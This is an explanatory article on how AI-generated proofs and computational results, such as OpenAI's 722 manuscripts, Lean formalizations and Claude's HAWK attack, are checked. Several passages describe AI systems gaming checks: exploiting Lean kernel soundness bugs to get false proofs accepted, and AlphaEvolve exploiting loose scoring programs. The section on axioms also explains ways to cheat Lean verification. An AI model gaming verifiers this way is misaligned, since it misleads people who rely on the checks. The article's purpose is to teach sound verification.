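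The method can therefore be tested on the simplest of these number systems, the Gaussian one, where it should reproduce Erdős's 1946 grid. Alon and colleagues note that the grid is an application of their lemma to that system.

The proof also depends on an existing theorem, by Golod and Shafarevich, to show that there are infinitely many suitable number systems. For a group described by *d* generators (its building blocks) and *r* relations (equations that the generators must satisfy), the theorem guarantees that the group is infinite if *r* is at most *d*²/4. In the companion paper's example, *d* is 5 and *r* is at most 6, just under the limit of 6.25. The theorem would not apply if there were a seventh relation.

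Alon and colleagues rewrote the model's proof as well as checking it line by line. Rewriting is a more demanding check than reading, because the person doing it has to supply every step. The model had controlled how several prime numbers behave in each number system, and Will Sawin, one of the nine, saw that a single prime is enough. The paper calls the original argument "unnecessarily subtle". Bloom considers the AI's proof completely valid but significantly improved by the people who worked on it.

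However, not all nine mathematicians examined each part of the proof. OpenAI's researchers asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, particularly the work of Golod and Shafarevich. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, writes that he lacks the background for a detailed assessment, so he discusses what the result shows about AI. He would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation", but that is a judgment of its importance rather than its correctness.

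The reading also revealed a problem with credit. Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, objected that the AI's paper did not properly reference a history of closely related ideas. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reproduces her comment. The companion paper names several of the mathematicians whose ideas the argument uses.

The disproof counts as confirmed. OpenAI chose these readers, but they didn't work for the company, and their verdict has held up. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later translated the argument into Lean, assuming two older theorems whose statements were compared by hand with the sources. Other mathematicians have also built on the result. OpenAI lists as follow-up research a paper by Bloom, Sawin and two co-authors showing that another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, is false for real numbers.

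### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and left much of the expert reading until after publication. The manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and some came with Lean code. In its introduction to the collection, the company warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the website of the computer scientist Lance Fortnow.

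That catalogue lists 188 papers, though it covers only theoretical computer science, combinatorics and some related subjects. Their topics range from faster matrix multiplication to the number of colors needed to color the plane. No single reader could judge them all. At two or three referees per manuscript, as in the second round of First Proof, the whole collection would need about 1,400 to 2,200 reports.

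Readers also had little besides the manuscripts to work from. TechSpot reports that OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 results but gave no access to the model, so mathematicians couldn't query it about unclear steps. The company says it followed advice on publication from an independent group of leading mathematicians. It did not accept the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models.

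OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a single sign error, a +1 where the paper's own convention required −1. An author can choose either sign convention, just as depths below sea level can be counted as positive or negative, but switching halfway through a calculation gives wrong answers.

Here the wrong sign made the argument appear to meet the precondition of a theorem it needed. With the right sign, the precondition fails and the theorem doesn't apply. As a much simpler example, every positive number has a real square root, but −1 does not. Someone who writes +1 instead of −1 can take the square root, and every later line may follow from the one before, so a reader who checks only that may find nothing wrong after the mistake.

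According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. A mathematician who read only one of the dependent papers and trusted the borrowed construction could have found every step sound. One of the three withdrawn manuscripts was about Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional geometric objects, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is another Millennium Prize problem. The withdrawn proofs fail, but the theorems could still be true.

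By 9 October OpenAI had also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The changes included:

- repairs to proofs
- corrections to the statements of results
- clearer descriptions of what a result assumes and which other results it depends on
- an update to an outdated citation.

A corrected statement is more serious than an outdated citation, which doesn't affect the mathematics, because it means the original version made a claim its authors no longer stand by.

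Together, the withdrawals and revisions affected 17 manuscripts, or about 2% of the collection. That figure covers only problems found and dealt with within three days, which is hardly enough time to read one difficult paper properly, so it is weak evidence of how many errors the collection contains. The release as a whole counts as narrowed, because OpenAI has taken back part of it but most of it stands.

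An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to correct mistakes promptly and withdraws papers it can't repair. The spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts. The comparison is reasonable for a single paper, and OpenAI attached an explanation of the gap to each manuscript it withdrew. But human authors don't usually post hundreds of papers in a day, which creates extra work for readers who didn't agree to do it.

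A group of professional mathematicians called 人类数学协会 ("Human Mathematics Association") issued a statement on 7 October. It objected that mathematicians had not asked for the work, called the release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Tao shared the statement. Expert reading is largely voluntary, so a boycott would leave more of these manuscripts unread.

### Hand checks in physics

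Physicists often have an advantage over mathematicians here, because a new formula usually has to agree with several known laws. In February 2026, OpenAI and a group of physicists announced a formula for a gluon amplitude. Gluons carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use an amplitude to calculate how likely a particular collision is. GPT-5.2 Pro conjectured the formula. An internal OpenAI model then arrived at the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

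The physicists checked the solution by hand with the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard procedure that builds the amplitude for many gluons out of amplitudes for fewer. They also showed that it meets four other requirements:

- **Soft theorem:** when the energy of one gluon approaches zero, the amplitude must reduce in a known way to the one for the remaining gluons.
- **Cyclicity:** moving the last gluon in the sequence to the front must leave the amplitude unchanged.
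- **Kleiss–Kuijf identities:** amplitudes for different orderings of the gluons must satisfy certain equations.
- **U(1) decoupling:** a particular sum of amplitudes must equal zero, because a particle resembling a photon would not interact with the gluons.

According to the preprint, none of these properties is evident from the formula itself. That makes the checks more informative, since a wrong formula would be unlikely to pass them all by accident. But the people who made the claim also did the checking, so it was not independent.

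OpenAI's announcement also mentioned a "formal proof". Huschenbeth (2026), in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, asked on a Lean discussion forum whether this meant a computer had checked the proof. David Michael Roberts replied that physicists probably meant an ordinary pen-and-paper proof. A Lean version would first have required someone to translate a good deal of particle physics into Lean, and he thought an AI company would probably have mentioned that work.

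Peer review doesn't always settle the matter either. A paper that the physicist Stephen Hsu wrote with help from GPT-5 passed peer review but drew criticism after publication, and Hsu replied to the criticism.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

Expert checking depends on the expert being right, and *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found several cases in which the expert was wrong. The team collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics and gave them to five AI agents. Most of the problems extend a known result by known methods. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Some specialists had used AI tools when preparing their solutions, so the team can't rule out leakage.

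OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 each. Its score was lower at first because the team had marked several more answers wrong. When the team rechecked those answers and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected the errors, Astra's answers to those problems all proved right.

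The one problem it failed, which no other agent solved either, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The team concedes that the intended solution involves some play on the terms of the question.

The weaker agents made some of the mistakes that readers of proofs look for. In a problem that adapts a published calculation from five dimensions to four, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 reused formulas from the original paper that are valid only in five dimensions. In a set of linked problems on the electronic structure of materials, GLM made a sign error early on and carried it from one problem to the next, much as in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts. Two of the questions turned out not to specify their conventions fully, so the examiners accepted more than one answer.

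Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, which they had converted into numbers that are hard to guess. This is much faster than reading derivations, and it doesn't depend on a reader noticing a misplaced sign. But an agent could reach the right number by a faulty argument and still get full marks. The specialists' errors were discovered because Astra's answers differed from theirs. If both had made the same mistake, Astra's wrong answer would have been marked correct.

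## Checking a proof by computer

None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error came with Lean code. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, because it requires proof that a theorem's conditions hold before the theorem can be used. This check doesn't depend on a reader's attention, but someone still has to confirm that the code states the same theorem as the paper.

### How Lean works

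A Lean file about a theorem contains definitions, a formal statement and a proof. For example, a file proving that the square of an odd number is odd first defines a whole number *n* as odd if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1. The formal statement is that if *n* is odd, then *n* × *n* is odd. To prove it, the author has to supply a whole number *m* with *n* × *n* = 2*m* + 1. The number 2*k*² + 2*k* works because (2*k* + 1)² = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, which the author also has to derive from the rules of arithmetic.

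A small program called the kernel then checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and accepts the proof only if every step passes. People and AI systems usually write shorter commands, which other parts of Lean expand into full steps. A bug in those parts does little harm, because the kernel still checks whatever they produce. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explain that this design suits AI-written proofs because only the kernel needs to be trustworthy.

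People writing a new proof rarely start from nothing, because they can use any theorem or definition in Mathlib, a shared library that volunteers began in 2017. It has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

Until recently, translating a long proof into such a language took years. Translating the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales. AI systems now do most of this translation, which specialists call autoformalization. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. Kakaes reports that by November the company could do it in 30 hours.

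Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been working on his own formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he explains that AI-written Lean code can be strong evidence, but that readers first need to test it by asking four questions. They are whether the formal statement matches the theorem in words, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement without extra assumptions, and whether the proof is valid given that Lean's kernel might have a bug.

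### Does the formal statement match the theorem?

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero. The version is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ does not equal *c*ⁿ for any natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3, but 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

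The two lines still compile, because Lean lets users write false statements. The kernel would reject any attempted proof, but it would accept a disproof that uses the three zeros. Someone who didn't read the statement could then announce that a computer had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

No automated check catches a definition that doesn't match its intended meaning. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with tiny files that pass every check. One proves that 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system that has only one number, where all sums are equal. Another proves that 1 is prime, using a definition of "prime" that leaves out the requirement to be at least 2. Both proofs are valid, and the only way to find the problem is to read the definitions.

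Reading a theorem's formal statement is quick if it uses only Mathlib's definitions, which human experts have checked. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check later that AI systems had formalized his papers correctly. Formal statements in other subjects are much harder to check. According to Buzzard, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib because the library still lacks some of the necessary concepts.

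The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the start-up Axiom Math formalized in November 2026, is even harder to check. About 5,600 lines contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list. He considers the successful proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, because leaving a group out of the list by mistake would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. A successful proof is weaker evidence when a mistake in the statement would make the theorem easier to prove.

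Lean can correctly check a proof of an easier question than the one originally asked, as it did with Erdős Problem 124. The problem asks whether adding distinct powers of certain numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, can produce every sufficiently large whole number. In November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle proved that the answer is yes, working from a formal statement that allowed 1 as a power because any of these numbers to the power zero is 1. The version that Erdős and three colleagues published in 1996 can exclude 1 and other small powers, which makes it much harder, and Aristotle's proof doesn't settle it.

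### Code that leaves out the main theorem

Sometimes the formal statement is accurate but isn't the result named in the paper's title. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October release. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. He adds that OpenAI never claimed it did, and thinks the company published before some formalizations were complete.

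His example is a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The paper claims to prove it without the usual restrictions, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement in itself. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the paper on the homotopy hypothesis, another well-known problem, has the same gap.

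This also helps to explain why people disagree about how much of the release Lean covers:

| Share of the 722 manuscripts | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 325 | Papers with some Lean code, according to Buzzard |
| 42% | about 303 | Another reported share |
| 40% | 290 | Theorems with Lean code, also according to Buzzard |
| 35% | about 252 | The 290 minus the 38 whose code omits the main theorem |

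Kakaes writes that formal proofs accompanied "about a third" of the results, which is close to the figure in the last row. The difference between 42% and 45% is only about 20 papers, and may come from counting on different dates or from counting papers that share code differently. The 35% figure is the most useful for judging how many main results Lean covers. As of mid-November, people had not yet asked all four questions about many of these files, though Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

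OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, released in December 2026, also mixes checked and unchecked claims. The conjecture says that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere has the sphere's smooth structure, which determines how calculus works on it. Lean accepted a proof that a counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers make further claims, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

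### Does the code compile?

Compiling a Lean project means running all of its files through Lean to check for errors. This is easy for a short proof, but Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried it with Anthropic's 13 million lines of code on Fermat. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

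He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because compiling a Lean file can run other programs on the computer. In theory, AI-generated code could delete the user's files.

The version of Lean matters too. The website behind Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* ran a similar check on 26 of its own Lean files. Two no longer compiled under the newest release. Thirteen of the statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved.

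### Does the proof rest on gaps or added axioms?

A proof can compile and still be unfinished. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof so that authors can work on other parts first. Authors can also declare an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone who declares "2 + 2 = 5" as an axiom can then prove it in one line.

To find such shortcuts, the checker types `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. Lean then lists every axiom that the theorem uses, including any used by earlier theorems that it depends on. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide, says that only three should appear:

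- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick a member of any non-empty collection.
- `Quot.sound` allows equivalent objects, such as ½ and 2/4, to count as the same one.

If `sorryAx` appears, there is a gap somewhere. The entry `Lean.trustCompiler` means the proof relies on a calculation that the kernel didn't check.

Someone determined to cheat could still change what the statement means, for instance by redefining the plus sign, or use low-level commands to add a theorem without the kernel checking it. The official guide groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones and recommends checking both with a tool called Comparator. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file with the proof left blank, and Comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement.

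De Moura's slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, give a small example in which a solver must supply a number called "large" and prove that it is greater than 37. The solver can answer 38 and prove that 37 < 38. If the solver changed the 37 to a 3, the submission would fail even with a valid proof, because the statement would no longer match the challenge.

### Can the kernel be trusted?

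All of these checks depend on the kernel working correctly, and a case in July 2026 showed that it didn't always. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Kumar's file had no gaps and no added axioms, and the kernel accepted it.

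The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. When Lean processes certain definitions nested inside others, the kernel is supposed to check that each value is of the right kind. It skipped part of this check, so a carefully built file could pass off one kind of value as another and derive a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), the security researcher Jonathan Brossard describes using the bug to prove that 0 = 1.

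Kiran Gopinathan traced the problem and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later, according to de Moura's account, quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator hadn't protected against the bug because it used the same kernel.

A separately written checker called nanoda had also accepted the false proof. It didn't have the same bug, but Kumar had built his file to exploit a different bug in nanoda as well. A second checker therefore makes cheating harder but not impossible. A mathematician's ordinary mistake is very unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs, but an AI system searching for ways to get a proof accepted might find both. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

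AI is also finding these bugs before anyone uses them to publish a false result. Patrick Hulin found an earlier one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers fixed it on 22 July, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). That bug didn't affect people who used Comparator. The notes for the September release, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), list fixes for three soundness bugs found in adversarial testing with AI, which may include the two from July. The developers also added more safeguards. After a fix, anyone can recheck an old proof with the corrected kernel, which takes far less effort than asking referees to reread a paper.

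### The ten results and Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's model proved the ten results that the company published in August 2026, and Lean accepted all ten proofs. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* examined the code from outside OpenAI. The ten main files contain no `sorry` placeholders, no added axioms and no calculations that bypass the kernel. The placeholders elsewhere in the release are in Comparator challenge files, which are meant to have blanks. OpenAI also listed the twelve main formal statements by name and file, so mathematicians can find them and compare them with the papers.

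OpenAI likewise proved its Navier–Stokes theorem, that the flow of a fluid with an outside force acting on it can break down in finite time. Seven specialists in formalization write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) that there seems to be little doubt that the solution is correct, although they find the written proof "mostly incomprehensible". The check in Lean gave mathematicians a reason to accept the theorem despite this.

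However, the written proof and the Lean proof are different. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, first use a school-level example to show how this can happen. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof of this fact that wrongly factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the result. Lean had confirmed the theorem by checking a different proof from the one they had supplied.

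They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its code. One lemma, or intermediate result, in the paper limits the size of one function using four extra derivatives of another. (A derivative measures how fast a function changes.) The corresponding Lean theorem needs five, which makes it weaker. The paper and the code also differ in both the bound and the argument for an estimate about the fluid's pressure. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper's own lemmas still need expert readers because Lean checked a different proof of the theorem, though they don't claim that the paper is wrong. A mathematician who wants to reuse the four-derivative estimate, for example, can't rely on the Lean code for it.

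Writing the paper after the formal proof can reduce this problem. Axiom's system works out its proofs in Lean, and mathematicians then write an explanation of each one. By May 2026, five leading journals had accepted papers produced this way, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released its model's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* unknowns, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Each condition involves at most three unknowns. The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies the whole list.

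Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods existed, but under the hypothesis, there is some fixed number *c* above zero such that every method needs at least about 2 to the power *cn* steps on the hardest puzzles. Refuting it requires a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. Such a method can still be very slow, so the refutation does not settle whether P equals NP.

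Lean checked OpenAI's proof. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release. The refutation is therefore confirmed in more than one way. The simpler proofs are especially useful because people can follow them without relying on Lean or OpenAI's translation of the problem into code.

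### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, far too long for anyone to check by reading it. Mathematicians and programmers checked it within about a day by going through Buzzard's four questions.

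The formal statement was the easiest part, because it was already in Mathlib and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. The code writes the negative even integers as −2(*n* + 1), where *n* is a natural number. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so the first is correctly −2.

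Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used Anthropic's Claude Code to run checks on the proof and published a log of them, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 files in the project compiled without errors, and the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also confirmed that the project's copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had altered the definition of the hypothesis.

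Three independently written checkers also accepted the proof. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. An older version of con-leche had neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it didn't support one of the constructions used. The newer version handled that construction.

The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib announced the next day that all four criteria were met and that they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was exactly the one in Mathlib.

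They also addressed the worry that the July bug had raised. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, each come with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. All the checkers worked on an exported file that contained only data, so malicious code in the library couldn't interfere with them.

The checks therefore proved the Riemann hypothesis before mathematicians had worked through the argument, and the claim counts as confirmed. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Sutherland, who expects that understanding the mathematics in detail will still take a lot of work.

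## Re-running a computational result

A computer can also settle many claims that involve no formal proof. If an AI system has produced a number, a list of points or a program, anyone who has the output can often test it directly, even if finding it took weeks. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works.

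The kissing number is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had fitted 593 balls around one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. A checker has to confirm that each ball touches the central one and that no two of the 593 overlap. Testing for overlaps means computing 175,528 distances between pairs, which takes a laptop about a second. The checker doesn't have to trust DeepMind or know how AlphaEvolve found the arrangement. However, the calculation doesn't show whether 594 balls would fit.

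### What a checker needs

A claim about a method, such as "this program is faster" or "this system designs better chips", takes more than the output to check. The checker needs:

- **The code**, in the version that produced the result and with the same settings.
- **The data** that the developers trained and tested the system on.
- **Suitable hardware.** A program tuned for one processor may be slow on another, and some systems need hundreds of processors to train.
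- **A fair baseline**, meaning a good older method that gets as much computing time and tuning as the new one. Almost anything looks impressive next to a badly configured rival.

The test itself can also be faulty, and this often shows in the numbers. One sign is a result that the hardware could not achieve. Multiplying two matrices (square grids of numbers) with 4,096 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications. A processor that can do 60 trillion a second needs at least 2.3 milliseconds, so a program that reports finishing in 0.02 milliseconds has probably skipped the work. Another sign is that the same test gives very different results when repeated. A checker can also submit a program that does nothing, and if that program passes, the test is faulty.

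### The elliptic-curve seeds

Many websites and devices encrypt data and sign messages using a set of elliptic curves that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2000. For each curve, a scrambling function turns a number called a seed into one of the curve's parameters. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found one that produced a curve it secretly knew how to break. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that they had some reason to worry, because the NSA had put a backdoor in another standard, one for generating random numbers.

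Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible, recalled scrambling a joke sentence like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but couldn't remember the exact wording. He died in early 2023. That October, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could work out the origin of five of the seeds. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, he described the task as partly a "historical password cracking challenge".

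Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the seeds came from timestamps, not from a sentence. The NSA's program started drand48, an ordinary random number generator, from the computer's clock. It then took 20 bytes at a time from the generator and tried them as a seed, moving on if the resulting curve was unsuitable. Starting the generator from 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997 produces the seed of P-256, one of the published curves, on the 1,842nd attempt.

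In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes how he confirmed the claim by writing his own version of the program. Given six timestamps from 1997 and 1998, it reproduced ten published seeds, including all five in his challenge. Each seed is 160 bits long, so even one exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. He paid the bounty, which tripled to $36,864 because the winners gave it to charity.

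It remains unexplained why the same six timestamps also produce 11 seeds that seem equally suitable but that the NSA never published. Valsorda considered several explanations, including a bug in the original program, but none fitted well. If the NSA could choose among the suitable seeds, it had some freedom to pick a weak curve, and Valsorda estimated how much. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so with 16 candidates for each second, the NSA would have had about a billion seeds (2³⁰) to choose from. The most worrying method that cryptographers had proposed for planting a weakness assumed about 2⁷⁰ seeds, a trillion times as many.

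Valsorda's program can't show how much of the work Claude did. He credits ten people at Anthropic with solving the riddle. Cook notes that the search took a lot of brute force and some cleverness to come up with possibilities to try.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Such schemes prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. In May 2026, HAWK was among nine schemes left in NIST's search for new standards, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). On 28 July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

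HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The designers start with a simple lattice and disguise it, and an attacker has to undo the disguise. van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already proved that this is far easier for someone who knows a certain kind of symmetry of the disguised lattice, but they had no way to find one. Claude found one, which Anthropic says took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who wasn't an expert on lattices.

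Straznickas and Weis (2026) give the mathematics of the attack in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. Anthropic released code that runs the whole attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target. The code computes a secret key from a public key, uses it to sign a message in the owner's name, and checks the signature with NIST's reference software. The Hacker News (2026) reports an expected running time of 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

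The versions intended for real use, HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, are still far too strong for anyone to run the attack on them, so a checker has to rely on the mathematics. Straznickas and Weis estimate that the number of steps needed for an attack falls from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. These exponents fall by only 28% and 37%, although Anthropic's announcement described the result as cutting the key strength in half. The size of the lattice problem that the attacker has to solve does roughly halve.

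The HAWK team confirmed that halving when it withdrew the scheme. It said the simple repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive. The claim therefore counts as confirmed, though by the designers' judgment rather than an outside re-run. The designers had been able to check the attack since June, when Anthropic sent it to them. On 29 July, The Hacker News looked for an independent reproduction of the HAWK-256 attack and found none.

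Other researchers were close to finding a similar attack. Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026), *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, which a cryptography archive received on 30 July, describes a weaker attack that uses a different method. For HAWK-512, the best earlier analysis required finding the shortest gap between points in lattices of 513 dimensions. Mureau and Pellet-Mary reduced this to 385, and Claude's method reduces it to 257. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that, in hindsight, his work with Pulles was only one modest step short of the result. Léo Ducas, who co-designed HAWK, says three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

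On the same day, Anthropic announced a second result that was much harder to check. It speeds up an attack by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack targets a weakened form of the encryption standard AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. Nobody can run it, because it would need about 2¹⁰⁵ messages encrypted with the same key. Anthropic instead tested the parts separately, ran the full method on a miniature cipher and calculated the rest. Anthropic says Claude found the attack in a week, but that two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

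### AlphaEvolve's 67 problems

AlphaEvolve is designed for problems where a computer can score the answer. A language model writes programs that each construct a candidate, such as an arrangement of points, and a separate program scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve repeatedly keeps the best programs and has the model vary them. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried it on 67 mathematical problems. They usually took no more than a few hours to set up a problem.

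AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, according to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026). The improvements include new bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which is about how small a set of points can be if it contains a line in every direction. The number of attempts is public, which is unusual. A rediscovery is a weaker result than an improvement because leakage of the known construction could explain it.

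The score is reliable only if the program that calculates it is. Tao warned that AlphaEvolve readily exploits loose tests. If the scoring program allows too much rounding error, for example, the system can get a high score by putting several points in almost the same place. A careful checker therefore recalculates the score with exact arithmetic instead of rerunning the original program. The version also matters because the team's public repository of problems has changed since the paper came out. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, cites the version of 11 July 2026.

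### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices. The method taught in school takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting each 4×4 matrix into four 2×2 blocks, then using his method both to combine the blocks and to multiply them, takes 7 × 7 = 49. DeepMind announced in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had reduced this to 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in 56 years.

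The method is easy to verify: multiply out its formulas and check that they give the right answer. But readers soon pointed out that older methods needed as few multiplications or fewer. Shmuel Winograd had published one in 1968 based on this identity:

*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ = (*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) − *a*₁*a*₂ − *b*₁*b*₂

The right-hand side has three multiplications and the left has two, but two of the three can be reused because *a*₁*a*₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and *b*₁*b*₂ only on a column of the second. A product of 4×4 matrices has 16 entries, and each needs two multiplications that can't be reused, which makes 32. The reusable products add eight for the rows and eight for the columns, for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970.

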